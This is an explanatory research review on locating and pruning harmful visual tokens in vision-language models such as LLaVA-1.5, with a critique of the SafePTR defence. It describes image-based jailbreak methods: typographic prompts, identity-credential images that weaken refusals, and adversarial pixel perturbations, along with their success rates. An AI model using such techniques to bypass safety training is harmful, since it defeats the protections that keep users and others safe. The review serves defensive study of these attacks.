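# Harmful content in the visual tokens of vision-language models, and whether it can be located and pruned without losing the image

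## What is a visual token, and what could make one harmful?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Many open models join an image encoder to a language model after each has been trained separately. The encoder turns a picture into several hundred vectors, called visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the user's words. Each token usually comes from one small square of the picture.

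Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but some images can make a model comply anyway. The language model receives an image only as visual tokens, so these tokens must carry the effect. If only a few of them do, a defence could find and delete them while keeping the rest of the image usable. Whether this can work depends on how the image is converted into tokens, and on what it means to call a token harmful when it is a vector.

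### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model is far weaker than current ones, but its weights are public, so anyone can inspect or change any vector inside it.

The model first resizes an image to 336 × 336 pixels. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding visual tokens to save computation, the image is then divided into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The patches go into CLIP, an image encoder trained jointly with a text encoder so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. In every one of CLIP's 24 layers, each patch can draw on all the others, so the vector that comes out at a patch's position may hold information from elsewhere in the picture. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information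 Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on "register tokens", background patches with unusually large vectors that seem to encode the image as a whole.

CLIP outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). A small two-layer network, the adapter, then converts each vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings. These converted vectors are the visual tokens. They have the same format as word embeddings, but Neo and colleagues note that decoding them through the model's vocabulary at this stage gives nothing meaningful.

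The visual tokens go in front of the text tokens, the words and pieces of words in the user's request. A request of 40 text tokens makes a sequence of 616. The language model, Vicuna-7B, passes this sequence through 32 layers, a count that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, the token's hidden state, and adds two updates to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

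Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. For each pair of tokens, attention computes a score $s_{ij}$ from a "query" vector of token $i$ and a "key" vector of token $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

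$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the part of token $i$'s reading that goes to token $j$. Token $i$ then receives the sum of the other tokens' "value" vectors, each multiplied by its share. (The model does this many times in parallel in every layer, with different learned queries, keys and values.) The shares always add up to 1, so when a token disappears, its share passes to the tokens that remain.

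The sum runs only over $k \le i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because the image comes before the request, no visual token can attend to the request. The hidden states at the 576 image positions are therefore the same whether the user asks for a caption or for something dangerous, and the difference arises only when the text tokens attend to them. Visual tokens can attend to a system instruction placed before the image, so it can affect their hidden states. The last text token can attend to the whole input, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from that token's final hidden state.

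### Why adding an image can weaken a refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Any tendency LLaVA-1.5 has to refuse comes from Vicuna, which learned it from text. The training that added images was not meant to teach refusal. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, developers using the LLaVA design first train the adapter alone on captioned pictures, then train the adapter and language model together on instructions about images.

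In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA-1.5 harmful questions alongside unrelated pictures. The model answered about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. It answered many more when the pictures were relevant to the questions. They hypothesize that the model draws on its vision-language training, which contained no safety examples, when the picture is relevant, and mainly on the behaviour of the original text model when it is not. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it against others.

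Their larger effects are harder to interpret. On illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 5.25% of questions given as text alone, 22.68% when they came with a generated picture of the key phrase, and 79.38% when the image showed the phrase in writing. But in the image versions, the researchers also replaced the phrase in the question with a reference to the image. So part of the rise may come from moving the dangerous words into the image, where text-based safety training does not recognise them, rather than from the mere presence of an image.

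Harmful answers can also come from the text rather than the image. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) took text jailbreaks that already worked on language models and paired them with various images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 60.3% of them with natural photographs, 63.2% with generated pictures, 62.1% with random noise and 59.9% with a blank image. Searching the visual tokens would not find the cause of these failures.

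### Test sets, judges and scores

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Lower is safer. For a test set $D$ of images $I$ and texts $x$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{100}{|D|} \sum_{(I,x) \in D} \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge finds the answer to } (I,x) \text{ harmful}]$$

Everything hangs on the judge. Three test sets recur in this literature.

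- **MM-SafetyBench** has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images, which makes 5,040 pairs. GPT-4 judges the answers, and Liu and colleagues found its verdicts on a par with those of three engineers. Later papers often use only some of the scenarios. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) kept eight, because even text-only models do badly on the other five.
- **FigStep** has 500 questions on 10 topics, shown to the model as writing in an image. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, had people read every answer, and counted a question as a success for the attacker if any of five tries produced a prohibited answer.
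- **JailBreakV-28K**, the set that Luo and colleagues built, combines 20,000 text attacks paired with images and 8,000 image-based ones. The judge is Llama Guard, a language model that classifies answers as harmful or not. Since most of the set consists of text attacks, a good result on it says little about visual tokens.

The attack success rate reported for a model can vary widely with the judge and the questions. For undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep-style images, Gong and colleagues report 84.0%, allowing five tries per question. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a token-pruning defence, reports 51.0% with GPT-4 as judge. Luo and colleagues report 8.35% with Llama Guard as judge and their own questions. The five tries probably explain little of the difference, since a single try on a 50-question subset already gave 82% on the larger 13B version of the model.

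The rules for judging an answer unsafe differ across papers, for example on professional advice. In MM-SafetyBench, a financial answer counts as unsafe unless it carries a disclaimer and a risk warning, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fails 92.16% of the time even without an image. On FigStep's financial questions, Chen and colleagues record 0% for the same undefended model. Results from different papers are therefore mostly not comparable, but results before and after a defence are, if the questions and judge stay the same.

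A model can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't understand the request. Liu and colleagues found models that looked safe because they misread the text in the image or strayed from the question, so they also measured how often a model refuses. This distinction matters for token removal. If the dangerous request is written in the image, a defence that leaves the model unable to read will lower the attack success rate, but it will also prevent the model from reading harmless text such as a menu.

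Most papers therefore report a second number, utility, which measures performance on ordinary, harmless image questions. MM-Vet, by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), has 218 open questions about 200 images, covering recognition, reading, knowledge, language generation, spatial awareness and arithmetic. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, and the total score is the average as a percentage. MME, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), has 14 subtasks with two yes/no questions per image and is scored without an AI judge. Its perception subtasks are worth a total of 2,000 points and its cognition subtasks 800.

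Liu and colleagues report that the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 scores 31.1 on MM-Vet and 1510.7 on MME perception. Each MM-Vet question is worth a little under half a point, so a one-point change means two or three answers. MME's yes-or-no format makes lost image detail harder to detect, because a model without that detail can still guess half of the answers correctly.

These numbers come from old, small models, but attacks still succeed on newer ones. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 more recent models. GPT-5 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 itself to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V.

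### Three senses of "harmful token"

Papers on this subject use "harmful token" for things that need not coincide.

A token is *harmful by content* when it encodes something dangerous that the image shows or spells out. In a violent scene from MM-SafetyBench, Chen and colleagues' method flagged the tokens over armed figures and smoke. It also flagged several background tokens, a first hint that a method can flag much more than the dangerous objects.

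A token is *harmful by perturbation* when it carries the effect of pixel changes that an attacker computed to steer the model. The picture can show anything. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which proposes a defence against such images, systematically masked visual tokens and found that the attack depended on a sparse subset of them.

A token is *harmful by effect on refusal* when it makes the model less likely to refuse, whatever it depicts. Wang and colleagues held the harmful request fixed and varied the picture shown with it. Identity credentials and authorisation documents weakened refusals especially strongly, though a badge or a signed form shows nothing dangerous. They compared whole images, so their result does not show which tokens weakened the refusals. Researchers can look for those tokens using the refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space that tracks whether the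 model will refuse.

Suppose a photograph shows a pistol and an official's identity card side by side on a workbench, with a bare wall behind, and an attacker has slightly altered pixels across the whole image. A search by content picks out the pistol. A search by effect on refusal may well pick out the card. A search by perturbation could pick out the wall, because the effect of computed pixel changes need not depend on the objects in the scene. Deleting the pistol's tokens would then leave the card's effect on refusal and the perturbation in place.

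It might even make things worse, because a visibly dangerous object can also prompt a refusal. The MM-SafetyBench results offer weak evidence of this. For malware, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.32% of the text-only questions but 20.45% with a generated picture of the key phrase, and for pornography the figure fell from 18.91% to 11.93%. The wording of the questions also changed, however, and the model may have understood them less often. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that dangerous content and weakened refusal occur together.

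The senses can also overlap. When an image contains a written instruction, the same tokens may be harmful both for their content and for their effect on refusal.

### What "localised" can claim

If a paper reports that harm is localised in 20 of the 576 visual tokens, it could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own experiment.

**The information can be read off the tokens.** A researcher trains a small classifier on the tokens' hidden states, or decodes those states into words, and detects the dangerous object. This shows that these tokens contain the information, but not that the model uses it or that the other 556 tokens lack it.

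**Removing the tokens stops the behaviour.** Ablation tests this claim by removing or neutralising part of the model's input or internals and observing what changes. A proper test compares this with removing the same number of tokens at random, since losing any large enough part of the image might disrupt the answer. It must also check that the model still understands the request, for the reason given above.

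**The tokens alone produce the behaviour.** To test this, a researcher would keep the 20 tokens and neutralise all the others, or move the 20 into a harmless image, and see whether the jailbreak still works.

Either of the second and third claims can be true without the other. If a picture contains two identity cards and either is enough to weaken the refusal, each card produces the behaviour alone, but removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who ablated single tokens would wrongly conclude that neither card matters. In MM-SafetyBench, by contrast, removing the written phrase from the image should stop the jailbreak, but the phrase doesn't cause one without a question that refers to it.

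The first claim is the easiest to establish, but it offers no protection by itself. A defence needs the second claim to hold. It can work without the third, but its designers should then expect attackers to find other tokens that work just as well.

### Deleting, zeroing, averaging and scaling

Experiments and defences use the same few operations on tokens, and the choice affects the result.

*Deleting* a token, or pruning it, removes it from the sequence and redistributes its share of attention among the remaining tokens, which increases their weights. For example, if a text token divides its attention among four tokens as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the first leaves the other three with weights of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

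*Zeroing* a token replaces its vector with zeros but keeps its position in the sequence. In Vicuna, a zero vector produces a zero key and therefore an attention score of zero, which the softmax still converts into a positive share. That share of the text token's attention goes to a vector that carries no information, so the rest of the image contributes less. A zero vector is also unlike anything in the model's training, so a change in the model's behaviour may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information.

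*Replacing by an average* is meant to avoid this. Neo and colleagues overwrote tokens with the mean visual token over 50,000 ordinary photographs. They chose this mean because visual tokens typically have much larger magnitudes than text tokens, and they wanted the replacement to stay within the range the model normally receives. Papers use "masking" for both zeroing and averaging, so it helps to check which method a paper used.

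*Scaling down*, or reweighting, multiplies a token or the attention it receives by a factor below 1. It is the gentlest option. Halving the attention weights takes effect immediately, but halving the token's hidden state does not change what attention passes to other tokens in that layer, because Vicuna normalises the length of each vector first. The effect appears only later, when the layer's updates are added to the smaller vector.

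Where in the model the operation happens also matters. Removing a visual token at the input keeps the language model from processing it, though CLIP may already have copied some of its information into other patches. Removing it at the eighth layer is weaker in one respect, because the text tokens could already attend to it in the first seven layers. Some defences deliberately remove tokens for a few layers and then restore them.

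## Does image content stay at the token positions where it appears?

Researchers have found that image content mostly stays at the token positions where it appears, though some spills over to other positions, which matters for pruning. They have tested this far more thoroughly on ordinary objects than on dangerous ones, but a pistol enters the language model by the same route as a dog. If the tokens over a dog didn't hold the dog, or if tokens all over the image held it too, there would be little point in looking for the tokens of a pistol. The comparison covers only tokens that are harmful by content, not those harmful by perturbation or by effect on refusal.

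### Overwriting one object's tokens

In 2024, Neo and colleagues tested two plausible explanations of where LLaVA keeps information about an object. The information might stay at the patches that show the object, or the language model might rely on the register tokens, which seemed to encode the image as a whole. They chose photographs from COCO, a large collection in which annotators have outlined everyday objects. Each photograph had fewer than four labelled objects and a small target that appeared only once. Models often infer objects from context, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor, so the researchers also made a copy of each picture with the target covered in noise. They kept a picture only if the model named the target in the original but not in the copy, which left 4,318 images.

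They then replaced chosen tokens with the mean visual token and tested the model in three ways. First, they asked it to describe the image and checked whether the description named the target. Second, they asked whether the target was in the image. Third, for 100 hand-picked images, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of answers that LLaVA-1.5 got right before the replacement but wrong after it. The token counts are averages for the first two tests.

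| Tokens overwritten | Number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Highest-gradient tokens | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
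| Random tokens | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

Position clearly matters. Losing 33 tokens in and around the object did far more damage than losing 250 at random. It also did more damage than losing the 40 tokens with the highest integrated gradients, which estimate how much each token contributes to the answer "Yes". This is discouraging for defences because Neo and colleagues located the object with COCO's outlines, whereas a defence has to find a dangerous object by some score. Integrated gradients are a respectable score, and they did worse than the outlines.

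The other complication is that overwriting only the object's own patches left two thirds of the descriptions intact. CLIP had probably copied some of the object into the neighbouring patches. Edge patches that show a sliver of the object may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Removing a small object took more than two and a half times as many tokens as the object covered, and the extra 21 or so neighbouring tokens mostly showed something else. If a pistol lies next to an identity card, some of those extra tokens may show the card.

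The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Except in the random rows, every published percentage for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers is a whole multiple of 1/39, so these results seem to come from about 39 pictures rather than 4,318. With a sample that small, one picture changes a percentage by 2.6 points. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model that uses a different language model, are consistent with a larger sample and show the same pattern. 28.5% of its yes/no answers went wrong when the object's tokens were removed, and 86.5% when the neighbouring tokens were removed too.

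### Larger tests and newer models

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the experiment on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images. They replaced the noise with inpainting, in which another model paints plausible background over the object. They also tested InternVL3.5-8B, a much stronger model than LLaVA. The table shows how often each model named the target when asked to list everything in the picture.

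| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Highest-gradient tokens, similar number | 44.0% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Random tokens, similar number | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |

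Here the object's own tokens account for most of the loss, and neighbouring tokens add less than they did for Neo and colleagues. The objects were larger, averaging about 8% of LLaVA's tokens, and the researchers counted every patch that the object touched, even by a single pixel, so the object's tokens already included those at its edge.

Surprisingly, overwriting the middle of an object and leaving a ring one token wide made almost no difference (second row). This may be partly because small objects have no middle on a 24 × 24 grid, so nothing changed in those pictures. Still, the result suggests that a defence which flags only the few most suspicious tokens in the centre of a weapon will not stop the model from recognising it.

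An object's tokens also seem to carry its identity without help from their arrangement. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within an object, all three models named it as often as before. In a further test they copied object tokens into the surrounding positions, and the models drew a correspondingly larger box around the object when asked for its coordinates. So moving tokens moves the perceived object, which is some evidence that the tokens are enough to produce the behaviour as well as necessary for it. (For InternVL, arrangement does matter when it draws boxes: shuffling within the object cut its accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%.)

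InternVL encodes each picture twice, once as a small overview and once as high-resolution tiles, so most objects appear in two sets of tokens. Overwriting an object's tokens lowered recognition by 9.5 points in the overview alone, 6.6 points in the tiles alone, and 50.1 points in both. The model can largely recognise an object from either copy, so a defence for this kind of model has to find both. Object content in video also appears to be concentrated in the object's tokens. *CircuitProbe* (2025) found that overwriting these tokens hurt video models far more than overwriting other groups of tokens.

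*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the rest of an image survives when one object's tokens are removed. The researchers used 614 staged photographs, each with one object beside, in front of or behind another. When they overwrote the first object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%. Its accuracy on the second object barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.3%, and was still 84.7% when they also overwrote the tokens neighbouring the first object's. Token removal can therefore remove one object and leave the other, at least in a scene with two well-separated objects.

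But in the same experiment, Qwen could usually still tell how the two objects were arranged after the first object's tokens were removed. It answered 96.1% of these questions correctly with the full image, 94.8% without the first object's tokens, and 89.7% when the adjacent tokens were removed too. The question names both objects, so the model needs only a rough sense of where each one was, and the average tokens that replace the first object's tokens may even mark its position. (The researchers report similar stability for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model scored 24.8% on a four-way choice with the image intact, which is already near chance.) Similarly, if the text of a dangerous request already names the object, the model may need little information from the image, and removing the object's tokens will not remove that information.

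### Tokens with nothing in them

These studies give little support to the rival guess, made in 2024, that register tokens hold the image content. Neo and colleagues found that overwriting these tokens changed almost nothing, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same in all three of their models. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a reason. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the tokens with unusually large vectors in CLIP's last layer, then compared the averages between images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, exceeded 0.99. Vectors that are nearly identical for every image can give the language model little information about any particular one. Deleting these tokens left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score at 52.8, compared with 52.7 before.

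About another 30% of LLaVA's visual tokens, which Fan and colleagues call dead, are also similar across images and receive little attention from the text. Deleting them raised the average score to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Only about 60% of the tokens carried information specific to the image.

Visual tokens that carry no content affect how to interpret the results of any pruning defence. A method that discards a third of the visual tokens with no loss of utility may have discarded only empty ones. Empty tokens also make random deletion, the usual control, less informative. If four in ten randomly chosen tokens are empty, random deletion will look harmless compared with almost any other choice. A fairer control would delete tokens at random only from those that carry content.

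### Reading a token as words

Ablation shows that a model needs certain tokens, but it does not reveal what they hold. The common tool for that is the logit lens. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to any token $i$ at any layer $l$:

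$$p_i^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{l})\big)$$

If the top entry for a patch of fur is "dog", that patch's token contains information about a dog, in a form close to the one the model would use to output the word.

Neo and colleagues applied it to 170 images with large objects. At the best layer for each image, typically around layer 26, an average of 23.7% of the object's token positions gave the object's name. Others gave finer detail, such as fragments of "diamond" and "cross" for the pattern on a sweater. Early layers gave mostly nonsense, so the researchers concluded that the language model gradually refines visual tokens towards words.

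Later work makes that conclusion doubtful. The logit lens compares every hidden state with vectors meant for the end of the network, so a token at layer 2 can carry content and still look like nonsense. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead ran about three million image captions through each language model, stored the words' hidden states at several layers, and found the ones closest to each visual token. A patch of a clock tower, for instance, matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting word, against 24% with the logit lens. The LatentLens share was high even before the first layer of the language model.

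That 68% does not measure localisation, because the judge saw the patch together with its eight neighbours and also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture. In a November 2026 correction, Krojer and colleagues added that in three models a few stored vectors were closest to most visual tokens regardless of the image, which had made those models look less readable than they were. They did not test whether the words affect the model's behaviour.

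Other evidence supports the idea that visual tokens are almost fully processed before they reach the language model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that copying visual hidden states from early layers into late ones left the model's predictions almost unchanged. A defence can therefore look for dangerous content at the input, before the language model processes it.

Finding exactly which tokens hold the content is harder. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built another lens from the attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer) that Qwen3-VL uses to read text. They could tell almost perfectly whether a photograph contained an object, such as a backpack, from the highest score for that word at any token. But when they used the same scores to map where the object was, the map overlapped poorly with the object's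 true area. The shared area divided by the total area that the two cover, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.25 for the 2B model, only slightly better than the logit lens.

This can be reconciled with the ablation results, though it seems to contradict them. Fan and colleagues found that about 2% of object tokens had the object's name among their five closest word embeddings at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. A token over a bus wheel, for example, may well be closest to "wheel" rather than "bus". So most of an object's tokens help the model recognise it even though its name isn't among their closest words. A defence that searches for tokens whose closest words include "gun" would find only a few of a gun's tokens, and the model may still recognise the gun from the rest.

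### Several attributes in one token

Even if a harmful token is located perfectly, pruning it may also remove content worth keeping. Fan and colleagues drew 70 images, each with a single object or a few letters small enough to fit inside one patch, and asked a model about the object, its colour and the count. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of them it also got the colour and the count right, so one token had carried all three. Its colour answers were less reliable when an item differed in colour from the patch around it, and the wrong answers tended to match the background colour.

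Six objects is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that one vector can carry several usable facts. Deleting the token removes all of those facts. This hardly matters for a patch that shows the trigger of a pistol, but a single patch in an image of a crowded workbench can contain the edge of a weapon, part of a label and the colour of the table.

It may be possible to remove one attribute and keep the others. Feucht and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from hidden states and added another's. Qwen3-VL-2B then called an ant an iPod, but it still mentioned the green stem underneath. In another picture, they replaced a tractor with a revolver. Sparse autoencoders, which split a vector into many separate features, are a more systematic way to separate attributes.

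### When the information moves on

Visual tokens keep their content through the layers, but in later layers the model no longer has to read it from them, because it has already been copied to the text tokens. Researchers trace this with attention knockout, which sets the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs of tokens in chosen layers. The attention weight becomes zero, so token $i$ receives no information from token $j$ in those layers.

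In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between sets of tokens, nine neighbouring layers at a time. They tested six types of question about photographs, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. When the question tokens could not attend to the image in roughly the first five layers, the probability of the right answer fell by about 60% on average. A second, smaller drop came around layer 10. The first drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects that the question asked about, and the second mostly from blocking the objects themselves. So the question tokens seem to absorb the general scene first and the relevant object a little later. In the middle layers, the last token then collects the result from the question tokens and takes little directly from the image.

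Neo and colleagues instead emphasised a direct path from the image tokens to the last token. In LLaVA-1.5, stopping the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal. Doing so in every layer reduced it only to 67%, so the model could still reach most answers by another route. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this route runs through the question's tokens.

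The practical consequence is a deadline for deletion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much a single visual token $k$ still contributes at layer $i$:

$$I_i(k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the right first word when token $k$ is the only visual token left after that layer, and $p_{\text{text}}$ is the probability when none is left. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers show large differences, with the informative tokens clustered around a baseball player, for example, and few in the grass. The differences fade from the ninth layer on. By layer 16, the average contribution was close to zero on MME, and deleting all 576 visual tokens there had almost no effect on the score. Two other studies of LLaVA-type models found similar results for the late layers. *HiDrop* (2026) reports almost no loss from removing all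 visual tokens after layer 24, but a catastrophic loss from removing them in early or middle layers. In *VisiPruner* (2025), deleting them at layer 26 changed accuracy on a set of questions about photographs from 61.95% to 61.91%.

Removing a pistol's image tokens at layer 26 would therefore accomplish very little, because the request's text tokens would already contain information about the pistol. Searching for the pistol at that layer is no better, since from the 14th layer on, the pruning methods that Wu and colleagues compared kept less information than random selection did.

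The layer after which the visual tokens can be removed depends on the model and the task. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was around layer 20 on general benchmarks and around layer 27 on those that require reading. According to Schaumlöffel and colleagues, the most important heads for recognition are in layers 16 to 22 in InternVL and mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that early removal does little harm to one-word answers, but that longer outputs need the visual tokens through deeper layers. Harmful answers are usually long, so late deletion could still make them less detailed. But whether the model refuses is usually clear from its first few words, so the short-answer results are probably a better guide to refusal. Models may also be vulnerable to jailbreaks at particular layers that benchmark questions would not reveal.

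### Writing inside the image

Many image jailbreaks rely on written words, and a short instruction may occupy only a handful of tokens. In Fan and colleagues' tiny pictures, the model could read "Jack" from a single patch, although it usually failed on strings that its vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "tT". Tokens over rendered text are also easy to interpret. With LatentLens, their closest matches were the words in the image.

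Feucht and colleagues placed random words on photographs and looked for the attention heads that put the right word into the answer. Neutralising the top 10% of heads, most of them in late layers, destroyed the ability to read. But the same heads also attend to a mouse when someone asks which animal is in the picture, and they output "feathers" when forced to attend to a bird's wing. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the reading heads in two generations of Qwen models overlap with the heads that retrieve and copy text in general. Disabling reading heads would therefore probably impair other abilities too.

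Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tried to remove the writing signal itself. They took photographs containing signs and labels, made copies with the text painted out, and recorded how the hidden states differed. Principal component analysis then gave them the directions $v_n$ along which the differences varied most. In the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation. To suppress reading, they subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along the top $N$ directions:

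$$h' = h - \sum_{n=1}^{N} (h \cdot v_n)\, v_n$$

They did this to every token, visual and text, so they did not need to locate the writing. At layer 18, reading accuracy fell by up to 69.6 points.

The side effects depend on the model. Removing five directions across layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B raised its counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered its spatial reasoning accuracy by two points. Removing five directions at layer 18 alone, where removal impaired reading the most, also lowered general visual question answering accuracy from 75% to 62%. In InternVL3.5-4B, where the writing signal peaks near the input, removing even one direction at layer 2 lowered spatial reasoning accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. At that layer, the model seems to process writing together with everything else.

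Steinberg and Gal also switched off the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended most selectively to text regions, and reading performance fell by only 8.2 points. Feucht and colleagues chose heads by their output instead, and reading collapsed completely when they switched off a similar proportion in related models. The setups differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason for caution about defences that use attention weights to decide which tokens matter.

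Models also appear to read text in images in their later layers. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) cites research that places reading deeper than any other visual function, which is consistent with the later deadline that Wu and colleagues found for reading benchmarks. A defence therefore has more layers in which to delete a written instruction than a pictured object. It still has to distinguish a dangerous sentence from harmless text such as a menu, because the heads and directions in these experiments process both.

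## Can harmful tokens be found by comparison with a safety instruction and then pruned?

Without annotators' outlines, a defence needs a score that it can compute from the tokens themselves. SafePTR, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, compares each token's hidden state with that of a sentence asking the model to answer safely. It prunes the tokens that differ most, then restores them two layers later. On three open models, it cut average attack success rates to between 0.4% and 8.0%, with no overall loss on ordinary benchmarks. But the experiments don't show that the pruned tokens are the harmful ones, or even that the improvement in safety comes from pruning visual tokens.

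### Looking for the vulnerable layers

Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers where an attack takes effect. They tested three open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B and the smallest version of DeepSeek-VL2, on attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Within a window of two or four consecutive layers, they removed the hidden states of whichever part of the input carried the attack, the image or the text. They moved this window through the network and measured the attack success rate at each position.

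Removing tokens at layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and at layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2 (counting from 0), reduced the success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%. The researchers call these the vulnerable layers. Removal in the very early layers or the later ones made little difference.

They give that one pair of figures for all three models. It is probably a favourable case, because the undefended models' average success rates on the two test sets are between 44.7% and 59.4%. They describe the intervention both as removing the attacking modality and as pruning harmful tokens. If they removed the whole image, the result is evidence about layers but not about which tokens matter.

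The vulnerable layers, 7 and 8 of a 32-layer model, may also simply be where the text takes in the part of the image it refers to. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, they found that the question's tokens picked up the relevant object at around layer 10. That is a quarter of the way through the network, almost the same relative depth as layers 7 and 8. If this explanation is right, removing the image at those two layers would disrupt harmless questions as well as dangerous ones.

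Repeating the layer-by-layer removal with harmless questions would help test whether the model had just stopped taking in the image. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test, but a later experiment of theirs comes close. When they pruned 80% of LLaVA's tokens at layers 7 and 8 and then restored them, the model answered almost no harmful requests but kept 78% of its MM-Vet score and 88% of its MME score. The pruning therefore disrupted harmful answers much more than ordinary ones, which counts against that explanation, though not decisively. Whether a model refuses can depend on its first few words, so a disturbance that barely affects its answer to a harmless question might be enough to make it refuse a dangerous one.

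### Distance from a sentence

To find the harmful tokens within these layers, Chen and colleagues score each token by its cosine distance from a safety instruction:

$$S_i^l = 1 - \cos(h_i^l, r^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, and $r^l$ is the representation of the safety instruction at the same layer. The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. A token counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.

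To justify this score, the researchers compared whole attack inputs that the models had handled safely with ones that had produced harmful answers, and measured how far each lay from a safety instruction. They took the instruction from AdaShield, a defence that adds written safety rules to the prompt. The safely handled inputs clustered nearer to the instruction. In LLaVA, the centres of the two groups were 0.11 apart on MM-SafetyBench and 0.14 apart on FigStep. In MiniGPT-4, the distances were 0.13 and 0.02.

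On FigStep, SafePTR cut the attack success rate against MiniGPT-4 from 53.4% to 3.6%, even though the model's safe and unsafe inputs were hardly separated there. If drifting away from the safety instruction causes jailbreaks, it is hard to see why a defence against drift should work so well where there was almost none.

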